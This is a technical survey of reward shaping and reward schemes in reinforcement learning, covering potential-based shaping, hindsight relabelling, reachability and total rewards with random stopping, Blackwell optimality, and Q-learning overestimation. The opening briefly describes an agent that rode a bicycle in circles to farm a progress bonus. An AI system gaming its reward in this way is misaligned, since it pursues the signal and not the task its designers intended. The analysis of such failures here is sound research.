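A badly designed bonus can also change which policy is optimal. In a 1998 experiment, an agent learning to ride a bicycle received a bonus for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in circles to collect the bonus repeatedly. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such failures to the form of the bonus and found a form that avoids them.

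Their method is called potential-based shaping. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is higher for states that seem closer to success. For a step from s to s′, the agent earns its normal reward plus the bonus

γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a run through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

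The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁), and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁). Every potential between the first and the last cancels in the same way, which leaves

γⁿ · Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The agent cannot influence Φ(s₀), the potential of its starting state. In an endless run, the other term goes to zero if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Every policy's expected return then changes by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

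A corridor of five cells shows how this works. The agent starts in cell 1 and earns a reward of 1 for entering cell 5, which ends the episode. Let γ be 0.9, and let the potentials of the five cells be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0. The last potential is 0 because the episode ends there. If the agent walks straight to the goal, it earns the following:

| Step | Bonus | Task reward | Discount | Contribution to the return |
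|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0.9 × 0.2 − 0 = 0.18 | 0 | 1 | 0.180 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.16 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.144 |
| 3 to 4 | 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.14 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.113 |
| 4 to 5 | 0.9 × 0 − 0.6 = −0.6 | 1 | 0.729 | 0.292 |

The contributions add up to 0.729, the same as the return without bonuses. If the agent first steps to cell 2 and back, it receives bonuses of 0.18 and then −0.2, the second of which is worth −0.18 after discounting. The two cancel, but the delay lowers the return to 0.59, with or without the bonuses.

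If the agent instead gets a flat bonus of 0.5 for every step to the right, walking straight to the goal returns 2.45. As in the bicycle problem, the agent can get a higher return by never reaching the goal, since going back and forth between cells 1 and 2 forever returns 2.63.

The bonuses cancel over the whole run, but they help Q-learning along the way. In cell 2, a step to the right earns 0.16 and a step to the left earns −0.2, so the agent can learn which way to go before it first reaches the goal. Wiewiora (2011) proves that potential-based shaping produces the same updates as initializing the Q-learning table with the potentials. The algorithm therefore starts from better estimates if the potentials are good and has more to unlearn if they are bad.

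*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates the theorem of Ng and colleagues that, if nothing is known about the environment or its rewards, a bonus based on transitions must be potential-based to guarantee that the best policies stay the same. The exceptions are harmless changes such as multiplying all rewards by a positive number.

Shaping does not always remove the slowdown caused by delayed rewards. Arjona-Medina and colleagues tested it on a task where only the first two of 20 moves matter. The correct pair brings an immediate penalty of 50 and a reward of 150 at the end, while every other pair brings an immediate reward of 50. Their method, RUDDER, learned the task exponentially faster than shaping with any of three potential functions. They explain that shaping keeps the original delayed reward, which the algorithm still has to pass back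 to the early moves.

### When a time limit ends the episode

The cancellation leaves the potential of the last state in the shaped return. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) notes that when training stops an episode at an arbitrary point, this state depends on the policy, so maximising the shaped return is no longer the same as maximising the original return.

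Suppose every episode in the corridor stops after three steps. The agent can no longer walk to the goal in time, but a lift from cell 1 takes three steps and reaches the goal with probability 0.4. Otherwise, it goes back to cell 1. Without bonuses, the lift has an expected return of 0.81 × 0.4 = 0.324, and walking has a return of 0. With bonuses, the lift's expected return is unchanged, but walking as far as cell 4 has a return of 0.437, so the agent earns more by walking even though it cannot reach the goal that way.

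The usual fix is to set the potential of every final state to 0. The walker then loses 0.437 at the end, which brings it back to 0. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that shaping normally subtracts each potential at the next step, but there is no next step after the episode ends.

*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that, with this repair, all runs from the same start that miss the goal have the same return, whether they almost reached it or went the wrong way. A method that compares whole-episode returns therefore gets no guidance from the bonuses until the first success. The paper keeps non-zero potentials at the end of the episode and gives up the guarantee in exchange for faster learning.

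### Partial credit for temporal logic formulas

A formula in temporal logic is normally either true or false, so a reward based on it tends to be sparse. Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, use a version for finite runs in which a formula has a value between 0 and 1. The designer defines a value for each basic fact, and a few rules combine them:

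- "Not φ" has the value 1 minus the value of φ.
- "φ and ψ" has the lower of the two values.
- F φ, "finally φ", has the highest value that φ has reached so far.
- G φ, "globally φ", has the lowest value that φ has had so far.

A monitor, a small program that runs alongside the environment, tracks these highest and lowest values. At every step, it gives a reward equal to the current value of the formula multiplied by a weight.

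One of their examples is Cartpole, in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The fact "balanced" has the value 1 when the pole is vertical, and the value falls steadily to 0 at an angle of 0.209 radians, about 12 degrees. At 0.1 radians it is 0.52. Since G takes the lowest value so far, one wobble to that angle limits the reward for G balanced to 0.52 of its maximum for the rest of the episode. A true-or-false monitor would give this wobble the same value as a perfectly steady pole.

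Adalat and Belardinelli compared graded rewards with true-or-false rewards in 12 environments. In 11 of these, agents trained with graded rewards had a higher average degree of task completion over training. The largest difference was in Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up a two-part arm and averaged 94.8% with graded rewards and 4.8% with true-or-false ones. In several other environments the difference was less than two percentage points. Graded rewards did slightly worse in Frozen Lake, a small grid with holes in the ice, with 59.0% against 62.2%. The reward functions that came with the environments did better than the graded rewards in 9 of the 12.

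The measure gives partial credit. In Cartpole, it averages the values for balance and for progress towards the goal, so it doesn't measure how often the agent fully completes the task. This matters because graded rewards are not always faithful. Suppose one policy always reaches a final value of 0.9 without ever completing the task, and another completes it with probability 0.8 and otherwise gets 0. If the final value is the reward, the first policy earns more on average.

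Partial credit can also mislead an agent. Adalat and Belardinelli found true-or-false signals simpler to use in small grid worlds, because the straight-line distance to a goal ignores obstacles such as walls. An agent that earns more for getting closer may keep exploring a dead end next to the goal.

### Learning from failed runs

A failed run can still show how to reach the state where it ended. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz et al., 2017) uses this to train agents. The training program stores each failed run twice, once with the original goal and once with the goal replaced by the state the agent reached, so that the second copy counts as a success. This copy is valid experience because the goal doesn't affect how the environment responds to the agent's actions.

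The method needs a policy that takes the goal as an input, so that practice on one goal can help with others. It also needs an off-policy algorithm, such as Q-learning, which can learn from actions that its current policy would not have chosen.

Andrychowicz and colleagues illustrate the method with strings of zeros and ones. The agent sees its current string and a target string, flips one bit per step, and gets a reward of −1 for each step until the strings match. A 20-bit string has about a million possible values. A deep Q-network, which is Q-learning with a neural network instead of a table, solved the task for strings of up to 13 bits without relabelling and up to 50 bits with it.

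Relabelling would not solve the 20-choice task, even though the numbers are similar. The bit-string agent is given its target and only has to learn how to reach it, whereas the agent in the 20-choice task can already play any sequence but has to find out which one wins.

The relabelled copies do not change the reward for any goal, so the best policy for each goal stays the same. Adalat and Belardinelli note that the estimates can still be biased. Suppose an action leads to a room with probability 0.1 and into a pit otherwise. If the agent takes it in 100 runs with some other goal, about ten end in the room. Relabelling turns these ten into successes for the goal "room" and the other 90 into successes for the goal "pit", so the copies for "room" make the action look certain to work. Runs in which the room was the original goal correct this bias, if there are enough of them.

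In *Do It for HER*, Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026) extend relabelling to tasks with several stages. They write the task as a formula and translate it into an automaton. The training program controls the automaton, so it can calculate the reward each movement would have earned from any other automaton state. It adds these hypothetical experiences to the data, then relabels the goals of both the real and the hypothetical runs.

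They tested this on four tasks in which a car has to pass one or two checkpoints and then reach a goal, with 20 training runs per method. In the hardest task, the car had to pass two checkpoints in either order and then park in a particular space at the correct angle. Only the combination of relabelling and hypothetical automaton states learned to do this. Relabelling alone had mixed results, and hypothetical states alone fell behind when the goal was hard to find. With a robot arm, no method was best throughout, but the combination usually did at least as well as the others.

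### A sparse reward that caught up

More guidance does not always lead to a better final policy. In the robot experiments of Andrychowicz and colleagues, relabelling worked better with a sparse reward than with a shaped one. *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Oppliger, Stifter and colleagues, 2026) makes a direct comparison on a practical task. The agent looks at X-ray images of a crystal and rotates the crystal until one of its main axes is within five degrees of the beam. It has 50 steps and can change each of two angles by up to ten degrees per step.

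Their dense reward pays for progress. If dₜ is the angular distance to the nearest target after step t, the reward for that step is

100 · (dₜ₋₁ − dₜ) / (d₀ · √t)

with an extra 100 for reaching the target. The division by √t makes early progress worth more than late progress. This bonus is not potential-based, because a step towards the target and an equal step back leave a small profit, though the reward for arriving is much larger. The sparse alternative gives −1 for every step and 100 for reaching the target. It technically brings a reward at every step, but the −1 is the same whichever way the agent turns the crystal.

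In five training runs with each reward on a cubic crystal, the agent learned more slowly with the sparse reward than with the dense one but reached the same final performance.

The sparse reward probably worked because the agent could find the target by chance. A cubic crystal has six equivalent directions that count as aligned, and with a tolerance of five degrees they cover about one ninetieth of all directions. An agent that turns the crystal at random for 50 steps will hit one of them fairly often. In Vastola and Rajan's terms, the spatial sparsity is mild. By contrast, only one random episode in a million earns a reward in the 20-choice task, even though it has fewer steps.

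## A reward for reaching a target state

In their earlier paper on omega-regular objectives, Hahn and colleagues give endless tasks such as the patrol an artificial end. They add a target state to the product of the environment and the automaton. Every accepting transition now leads to the target with probability 1 − ζ, where ζ (zeta) is just below 1; otherwise the run continues as before. The agent earns +1 for reaching the target, which ends the episode, and nothing for anything else.

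The learning algorithm is unchanged. After each accepting transition, with probability 1 − ζ, the program that runs the automaton gives the reward and ends the episode. At ζ = 0.99, each accepting transition has a 1% chance of being rewarded, and an episode can be rewarded only once.

A patrol robot in either of the two loops collects tickets forever, so it wins with probability 1. The loop's speed affects only when it wins. A robot in the trap gets no tickets. The expected return is therefore 0.9 for the risky route and 1 for the safe route, which equal each route's probability of doing the task.

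### Why the highest reward goes to the right policy

The patrol task is an easy case because the robot has no successes before it enters the trap. In general, a run can collect some tickets and win before it gets trapped. The proof that the scheme is faithful limits the effect of such wins.

For any policy that depends only on the current state, let a be its probability of doing the task and p its probability of reaching the target. Without the target, every run ends up in a set of states that it never leaves. With the target added, a run that enters such a set reaches the target with probability 1 if the set contains an accepting transition, and can no longer reach it otherwise. Every run that would have done the task therefore reaches the target, so p is at least a.

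The excess of p over a comes from runs that win on their way to a trap. A run with k successes on the way wins with probability 1 − ζᵏ, which is at most k · (1 − ζ). Let f be the expected number of successes before a run enters its final set. Averaging over all runs gives

a ≤ p ≤ a + (1 − ζ) · f

There are only finitely many policies of this kind, so f has a largest value among them. There is also a smallest gap δ (delta) between the best success probability and the next best one. Suppose that ζ is so close to 1 that, for the largest f,

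(1 − ζ) · f < δ

A policy that is not the best then has a p below a + δ. This is at most the success probability of the best policy, which in turn is at most the best policy's p. So no inferior policy can earn the highest reward. The proof by Bozkurt and colleagues allowed errors of only up to half the gap, because their errors could go in either direction. Here the error can only raise p, so the proof allows errors of up to the whole gap.

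For example, suppose one route has twenty successes and then a trap, so its probability of doing the task is 0. A second route leads straight to an endless loop of successes with probability 0.5, and otherwise straight to a trap. With f = 20 and δ = 0.5, the proof guarantees that the second route ranks higher for every ζ above 0.975, though this holds from about 0.966 upwards. At ζ = 0.9 the order is wrong, because the first route earns 0.88 and the second earns 0.5.

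If some policy can do the task with probability 1, every ζ between 0 and 1 works. A path that enters a trap after k successes keeps a fraction ζᵏ of its probability. This fraction is never zero, so a policy that might get trapped always has a p below 1. In theory, the patrol task therefore does not need a ζ near 1.

A designer who doesn't know whether success is certain needs the threshold, but both f and δ depend on the transition probabilities. Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, object that certifying a fixed ζ in advance requires estimating those probabilities, which model-free algorithms such as Q-learning are meant to avoid.

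A worst-case bound on the gap is little help. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, prove that the values of two policies are either equal or differ by at least

(2D)^(−2·|A|·|S|) · 2^(−2·|S|)

where |S| is the number of states, |A| the number of actions, and D the largest common denominator of the probabilities for any one action. For ten states, two actions and D = 10, this is about 10⁻⁵⁸. Real gaps are probably much larger. Their own algorithm works with a tolerance that halves at every stage, and on a typical benchmark it had found an optimal policy by the second stage, when the tolerance was still 1/4.

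### What a ζ close to 1 costs

Choosing ζ very close to 1 to be safe makes the reward rare. The table shows both effects for the route with twenty successes and a trap, a route that should earn 0.

| ζ | Return of the route that ends in the trap | Average number of successes before a reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.88 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.18 | 100 |
| 0.9999 | 0.002 | 10,000 |

Hahn and colleagues describe these rewards as sparse in their later paper. In Q-learning, if a loop succeeds at every step and its entry is Q, each success raises the entry by α · (1 − ζ) · (1 − Q) on average. An entry that starts at 0 therefore needs about 1/(α · (1 − ζ)) successes to get 63% of the way to its correct value of 1. At α = 0.1, that is 1,000 successes for ζ = 0.99 and 100,000 for ζ = 0.9999.

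Noise is less of a problem. Once the entries are correct, winning and continuing in the loop are both worth 1, so the lottery no longer adds randomness to the learning target.

Hahn and colleagues tested the effect of ζ in an environment they call "deferred", which has 41 states and a single decision between two routes. One route has successes along the way but ends in a loop without any. The other has no successes until it reaches a loop where they continue forever. For each value of ζ, they ran Q-learning five times, with 20,000 episodes of length 80.

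At low ζ, the learned values of the two routes were almost the same. Their program picks at random among actions with nearly equal values, so the policy did the task with probability 0.5. As ζ rose, the learned value of the bad route fell until the two values were no longer close enough to count as equal, and the probability jumped to 1. The bad route's value kept falling and reached 0 at ζ = 0.9999.

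This fits the theorem, which guarantees that the good route ranks higher at every ζ but not by how much. With twenty passing successes and ζ = 0.7, for example, the expected returns differ by 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008, which an algorithm that estimates values from samples can easily miss.

### Runs that stop too early

The returns of 0.9 and 1 in the patrol task assume that every run continues until the robot wins or gets trapped. Suppose instead that the training program stops every run after 100 steps, and the algorithm scores each route by what its runs have earned. At ζ = 0.99, the robot collects 100 tickets on the risky route if it avoids the trap, and 50 on the safe route:

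- risky route: 0.9 · (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) = 0.571
- safe route: 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.395

The order is wrong for much the same reason as under the simple reward. The faster loop has more chances to win in a short run.

For an even number of steps T, the safe route earns more when 0.99^(T/2) is below 1/9, which requires episodes of at least 437 steps. A higher ζ requires longer episodes, about 44,000 steps at ζ = 0.9999. So a designer who raises ζ to make the scheme faithful also has to lengthen the episodes, or the change can make the scheme less faithful.

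This error affects methods that learn from whole-episode returns. A bootstrapping method can avoid it by treating the cut as an interruption instead of an end. The last update then uses the estimated value of the next state, as it would in the middle of a run. Chang and Bansal specify this for the version of their algorithm that learns after each episode. A patrol robot in the safe loop then carries its estimate from one episode to the next, so the estimate can keep rising towards 1 even if no single episode is long enough. Recording a value of 0 at the cut brings back the bias towards the faster loop.

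An ordinary discount factor has a similar effect to a time limit. With γ applied at every step, the expected returns are

- risky route: 0.9 · (1 − ζ) / (1 − ζγ)
- safe route: (1 − ζ) / (1 − ζγ²)

At ζ = 0.99 and γ = 0.99, the risky route earns 0.45 and the safe one 0.34. The safe route earns more only if γ is above about 0.9987 or, as with the simple reward, below about 0.11. When ζ is near 1, the upper threshold for this task is the γ at which 1 − γ is about an eighth of 1 − ζ. At ζ = 0.9999, that threshold is about 0.99999.

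This problem extends beyond the patrol task. Palasamudram and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Alur and colleagues that no translation of reachability tasks into discounted rewards preserves the best policies in general.

### Loops that keep false values

The sums of rewards stay finite without the discount, because the reward is at most 1 per run. But leaving the discount out also removes the guarantee that Q-learning converges, which weakens the claim that the reachability reward works with any off-the-shelf algorithm.

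The simplest failure occurs when a trap's entries start at 1. Each step in the trap gives no reward and leads back to the trap, so the learning target is 0 + 1 = 1 and the entry never changes. In the patrol task, the risky route would appear to be worth 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 1 = 1, the same as the safe route. With a discount, the false value would shrink, but slowly. At α = 0.1 and γ = 0.999, it loses 0.01% per update and takes about 7,000 updates to halve.

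The same problem occurs in methods that estimate the transition probabilities. Palasamudram and colleagues describe a start state that leads to the goal half the time and otherwise to a loop of two states with no way out. Their method calculates a lower and an upper bound on the probability of reaching the goal. The upper bounds start at 1, and those of the two loop states stay there because each is calculated from the other. The bounds for the start state therefore settle at 0.5 and 1, although the true value is 0.5. Merging the loop into a single state and setting its value to 0 fixes this.

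Starting all entries at 0 prevents this particular error, but another kind of loop can make a lucky overestimate permanent. Hahn and colleagues give an example with ζ = 1/2 and α = 1/2. In the start state, action b leaves the agent where it is. Action a is a success, which leads to the target half the time. Otherwise, it leads back to the start or into a dead end, with equal probability. The true value of the start state is 2/3.

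Suppose the agent takes action a in three episodes and wins each time. The entry for a rises from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. If the agent then repeatedly tries action b, which does nothing and leaves it in the same state, the entry for b also rises to 0.875, because its learning target is the highest entry in that state. Later losses pull the entry for a down to around 0.72 on average. They don't lower the entry for b, because the highest entry in the state is never lower than the entry for b itself. The agent now prefers b, and a policy that always chooses b never reaches the target.

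Correct values would not fully solve this problem either. Without discounting, doing nothing once does not reduce the expected return, so the correct value of b is also 2/3. An agent that always takes an action with the highest value may wait forever. In their earlier work, Hahn and colleagues deal with such ties by choosing at random among the best actions, so the agent eventually takes the useful one. This works only if the learned values are accurate.

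### A discount close enough to 1

Hahn and colleagues therefore use Q-learning with a discount and justify it with Blackwell optimality, a concept from the 1960s. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it has the highest discounted return for every γ above some value below 1. If every policy has a finite expected total reward, a Blackwell-optimal policy also has the highest return without discounting. This condition holds for the reachability reward, so Q-learning can keep its convergence guarantee and still find the right policy if γ is close enough to 1.

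Such policies exist because, in a finite environment, each policy's return is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. Two different such functions can cross only a finite number of times, and there are finitely many policies to compare, so the ranking stops changing after the last crossing below γ = 1. In the patrol task at ζ = 0.99, the returns of the two routes cross at about γ = 0.11 and γ = 0.9987, and the safe route has the higher return between the second crossing and γ = 1.

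Even when a Blackwell-optimal policy is optimal at the chosen discount factor, a learning algorithm may return a different policy. For example, a Blackwell-optimal policy may be optimal from γ = 0.9 upwards, while another policy ties with it at γ = 0.95 but is worse without discounting. Q-learning at 0.95 could return either. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs (2023)* therefore introduces the Blackwell discount factor, above which every policy that is optimal for the discounted return is also Blackwell optimal, and proves that every finite MDP has one.

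Its exact value depends on the unknown environment, but there are formulas for a safe upper limit. The one that Hahn and colleagues quote is

1 − 1 / ((n!)² · 2^(2n+3) · M^(2n²))

for n states and probabilities whose numerators and denominators are at most M. The patrol task at ζ = 0.99 fits into six states (the start, one state for the risky loop, two for the safe loop, the trap and the target), with M = 100. The formula then requires a γ within about 10⁻¹⁵⁴ of 1. A computer with standard 64-bit numbers would round this to exactly 1.

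Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, prove a much better limit. They study two-player games, of which an MDP is the one-player case, and express the discount as an interest rate ρ (rho), with γ = 1/(1 + ρ). If all rewards are whole numbers between −W and W, and M is a common denominator of all the probabilities, it is enough for ρ to be below

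1 / (4 · W · Mⁿ⁻¹ · C)

where C is the number of ways to choose half of n + 1 items, rounded down. For the patrol task, W is 1 and C is 35, so γ has to be within about 7 · 10⁻¹³ of 1. The real threshold is only about 0.0013 below 1. Allamigeon and colleagues note that the work for some model-free methods grows with the cube of 1/(1 − γ). At the guaranteed value, that cube is about 10³⁶.

No general formula can do much better, because it must hold for every environment with the same parameters, including one constructed by Allamigeon and colleagues. In that environment, the agent can give up a fixed amount of reward for a chance at a permanent stream of reward. The attempt succeeds only if n − 1 consecutive random steps all succeed, each with probability 1/M. Otherwise the agent returns to the start. With six states and M = 100, one attempt in ten billion succeeds, so trying is worthwhile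 only if γ is within about 10⁻¹⁰ of 1.

In practice, designers treat γ as a setting to tune, with no proof that the value they choose is high enough for their environment.

### Convergence without a discount

Two papers from 2026 avoid the discount and prove that learning still converges. Palasamudram and colleagues do this by estimating the transition probabilities. Their algorithm needs a lower bound on the smallest probability in the environment. This bound is unknown, so in stage k the algorithm assumes it is 1/2ᵏ, runs enough simulations for that value, and calculates the best policy for the estimated environment. Each stage also halves the accepted error and the accepted probability of failure.

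The guess also helps to detect loops without an exit. If every exit has a probability of at least 0.01, an agent that tries an action 688 times without leaving can be 99.9% sure that the action has no exit. The algorithm then merges the loop into one state. Because the guesses eventually become low enough and the failure probabilities have a finite sum, only finitely many stages produce a suboptimal policy, with probability 1, though the algorithm cannot detect when the last of these stages has passed.

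Chang and Bansal prove a similar result for Q-learning itself. Their algorithm, Quasar, is ordinary Q-learning with γ = 1. The Q-table entries start at 0, except at final states, where they stay fixed at 1 for a target and 0 for anything else. The learning rates must shrink at the pace Watkins and Dayan required, and the agent must keep exploring. The decisive assumption is that the agent cannot stay forever in any non-final region, whatever it does. This rules out the do-nothing action in the example above.

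Under this assumption, the expected time to the end of a run plays the role of the discount. Let T be the longest expected time from any state, under the policy that delays the end the most. If errors are measured relative to the expected time remaining, an exact update of all entries multiplies the largest error by at most 1 − 1/T. In the patrol task at ζ = 0.99, with the trap declared final, T is 200 and the factor is 0.995. At ζ = 0.9999, the factor is 0.99995. The algorithm does not need to know T, but a ζ closer to 1 still slows it down.

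Chang and Bansal prove that the entries converge to the correct probabilities with probability 1. From some point on, the policy that takes the action with the highest entry is exactly optimal. This does not apply to the agent's behaviour during training, because the agent keeps taking random actions.

They tested two versions on nine standard benchmarks. One updates the table after every step. The other waits until the episode ends and then updates it in reverse order, which carries a reward back along the whole path at once. In a benchmark where the goal is at least 76 steps away, the step-by-step version still estimated a true value of 1 as 0 after 280 million samples, although every episode had reached the goal. The reverse version needed 215 samples. It converged on all nine benchmarks within 36 hours, while the algorithm of Palasamudram and colleagues got its error below 0.01 and kept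 it there on only two.

But most of these benchmarks are easy for the reverse version. In six of them the correct answer is 1. The first update of an entry overwrites it completely, so a single successful run can set the estimate for the start state to 1, even if it succeeded by luck. In another the correct answer is 0.00002, so an initial estimate of 0 is already almost right. In the remaining two the answers are 0.551 and 0.5, and the algorithm needed about ten thousand and ten million samples, respectively, to bring the error below 0.01.

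The assumption about loops is also restrictive. Three of the nine benchmarks violated it, and Chang and Bansal merged the loops before training. Merging them requires knowing which transitions are possible, information that a model-free algorithm does not normally have. Chang and Bansal name general environments as the most pressing next step.

Quasar has no parameter like ζ because it starts from a task that already has a target. An endless task such as the patrol needs one first. If all the possible transitions are known, a program can find the loops in which the robot can succeed forever and make them targets. If they aren't known, the lottery of Hahn and colleagues can create a target during learning, but the designer again has to choose ζ without knowing the threshold.

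## A reward for every success, with random stopping

Under the reachability reward with ζ = 0.99, a patrol robot completes 100 checks on average before it earns any reward. Hahn and colleagues therefore propose a second scheme, the total reward. A run still ends with probability 1 − ζ at each accepting transition, but the agent now earns +1 for every accepting transition, including the one that ends the run. Its return is the undiscounted sum of these rewards.

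On the safe route, the robot earns a reward every second step until the run ends, the same frequency as under the simple reward. Like the reachability reward, this scheme requires no change to the learning algorithm.

### Why both schemes rank policies alike

For every policy, one equation links the two schemes:

probability of reaching the target = (1 − ζ) · expected total reward

To prove it, let pₙ be the probability that a run contains at least n accepting transitions. At the nth one, the run goes to the target with probability 1 − ζ, whatever happened before. The probability of reaching the target at exactly that point is therefore (1 − ζ) · pₙ. A run can reach the target only once, so these probabilities add up:

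probability of reaching the target = (1 − ζ) · (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + …)

The sum in brackets is the expected number of accepting transitions, because a run with exactly three of them, for example, counts once each in p₁, p₂ and p₃ and in no other term. Each accepting transition earns +1, so the sum is also the expected total reward.

The sum is finite. A run with n accepting transitions has continued after at least n − 1 chances to stop, so pₙ is at most ζⁿ⁻¹ and the expected return is at most 1/(1 − ζ). A policy reaches this maximum exactly when it does the task with probability 1. At ζ = 0.99, the expected return is 100 for the safe route and 90 for the risky route, a hundred times their expected returns under the reachability reward.

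The factor is the same for every policy, so it doesn't change the ranking, and the total reward is faithful above the same threshold for ζ. The total reward also ranks the two routes wrongly in episodes of 100 steps, because the proof applies equally to runs that the training program cuts off.

The wording of the paper's theorem inverts the factor, giving the probability of reaching the target as r/(1 − ζ) for an expected reward of r. That would make the probability 10,000 on the safe route. The formula displayed below the wording and the proof are both correct. *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2020) makes the same mistake in a shorter account of the construction.

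### A route that never fails, with a return that varies

The extra rewards come with more variance. On the safe route, the return is the number of successes up to and including the one that ends the run, which has a geometric distribution with mean 1/(1 − ζ) and standard deviation √ζ/(1 − ζ). At ζ = 0.99 these are 100 and 99.5. Half of all runs earn 69 or less, and one in twenty earns about 300 or more. All of this variation comes from the random stop the designer added, because the robot does exactly the same thing in every run.

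| Scheme at ζ = 0.99 | Route | Expected return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| reachability reward | risky | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| reachability reward | safe | 1 | 0 |
| total reward | risky | 90 | 99.0 |
| total reward | safe | 100 | 99.5 |

This trade-off is a bad one for a method that learns from whole-episode returns. Suppose the method runs each route the same number of times and compares the average returns. For the true difference to be twice the standard error, it needs about 36 runs per route under the reachability reward and about 790 under the total reward.

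Q-learning looks better at first sight, because each learning target contains only one random draw. If the Q-table's entries are correct, the target for a success is 1 plus the next value. The next value is 100 if the run continues, which has probability 0.99, and 0 if it stops. The target's standard deviation is therefore about 10, a tenth of the whole return's.

In a loop, however, the next entry can be the same one that the algorithm is updating, as in the risky loop, where the robot succeeds at every step. At α = 0.1, each success without a stop raises the entry by 0.1, and a stop lowers it from 100 to 90.1. The entry repeatedly climbs slowly and drops suddenly, with a standard deviation of about 23. The two routes' values differ by only 10, so the table will often rank them wrongly.

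### Less noise early, more noise late

The denser reward does not make Q-learning faster on average. To compare the schemes on one scale, multiply the entries under the total reward by 1 − ζ, so that both range from 0 to 1 when they are correct. If the next entry is q on this scale, the average learning target for a success is the same under both schemes:

(1 − ζ) + ζ · q

In a loop that never fails, an entry therefore rises towards its correct value no faster than before. What differs is the standard deviation of the target:

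- reachability reward: √(ζ(1 − ζ)) · (1 − q)
- total reward: √(ζ(1 − ζ)) · q

The reachability reward is noisy while the entries are low and becomes less noisy as they approach 1. The total reward has little noise at first and becomes noisier as the entries rise. At ζ = 0.99, the first success in a new loop always raises an entry under the total reward, but 99 out of 100 first successes leave the table at 0 under the reachability reward. The total reward should therefore help an agent find a promising loop early, but hinder it later when it has to compare two good ones.

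### An entry that grows without limit

The total reward also worsens a failure from the last section. In that example, with ζ = α = 1/2 and no discount, a few lucky wins left the entry for the do-nothing action b permanently too high. The other action, a, is a success that returns the agent to the start with probability 1/4 and otherwise ends the run or leads into the dead end.

Under the total reward, the true value v of the start state satisfies v = 1 + v/4, so v is 4/3. This is the old value of 2/3 divided by 1 − ζ, as the equation above requires. The lucky event is now a return to the start, because the agent collects 1 and keeps the value of that state as well. As long as a has the highest entry, such a return changes it to

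1/2 · Q(a) + 1/2 · (1 + Q(a)) = Q(a) + 1/2

Four returns in a row, which have probability 1/256, raise the entry for a from 0 to 2. If the agent then takes action b three times, the entry for b rises to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75. Stops and dead ends later lower the entry for a, but, as before, nothing lowers the entry for b.

The next lucky streak starts from this higher level. A return to the start now adds 1 to whatever value is stored for b, so a long enough streak always lifts a's entry above b's, and b's entry then rises again. Growth continues, but more slowly. Once b's entry reaches 100, a's entry averages about 26, and seven returns in a row lift it above 100, which happens about once in 16,000 attempts. With unlimited training and continued exploration, the entries grow to infinity with probability 1.

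With the reachability reward, a run in this example earns at most 1, so an entry that starts at 0 can never exceed 1. The total reward has no such limit, since a single run can contain any number of successes. Its entries can be infinite even though the task's success probability is 0 under every policy, because repeating action a eventually leads to the dead end and action b never succeeds.

(The last lines of the example in the paper swap the two actions. The entry that reaches n/2 after n lucky returns is the one for a.)

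### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Q-learning also overestimates values in more ordinary environments, without the example's do-nothing loop, because the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high by chance. Van Hasselt (2010), in *Double Q-learning*, compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who overestimated the prize the most. Mathematically, the expected maximum of several estimates is at least as large as the maximum of their expected values.

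The bias grows with the number of actions, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) shows for actions of equal value whose estimates have independent, normally distributed errors. If those errors have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by an average of 0.56 with two actions and 1.54 with ten. Overestimates also spread more easily than underestimates. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) explains that an agent tends to select the overestimated action, so the error in that action's estimate passes into the targets for earlier states.

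Loops then multiply the error. Suppose the patrol robot could leave each success in two equally good ways, and fresh errors of +1 or −1 kept occurring in the two estimates. The higher one would be too high by 0.5 on average. At ζ = 0.99, the learned value v of the loop would settle where

v = 1 + 0.99 · (v + 0.5)

which gives 149.5 instead of 100. An error of 1% in the single estimates has become an error of nearly 50% in the value of the loop.

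Van Hasselt demonstrated the effect in roulette. The agent can choose among 170 one-dollar bets, almost all with an expected loss of 5.3 cents, or stop playing for a payoff of zero. After 100,000 rounds of updating every action, Q-learning with learning rates of 1/n estimated the value of every bet at more than 22 dollars. That experiment used a discount factor of 0.95, which limits such errors more than random stopping at ζ = 0.99 does.

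Roulette has random payouts, while the total reward scheme gives exactly 1 for every success. But van Hasselt points out that random transitions cause the same overestimation, and the random stop is a random transition. Hahn and colleagues blame this bias for value estimates up to about 3.5 times too high in their own experiments with the total reward.

### A discount, a cap or a smaller learning rate

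Discounting restores Q-learning's convergence guarantee, and by Blackwell optimality, a γ close enough to 1 preserves the right ranking. In the example with actions a and b, a false entry for b then shrinks whenever the agent takes b and finds nothing better. But with α = 1/2, the entry takes about 1,400 such updates to halve at γ = 0.999, and about 139,000 at γ = 0.99999, the value Hahn and colleagues used in their experiments.

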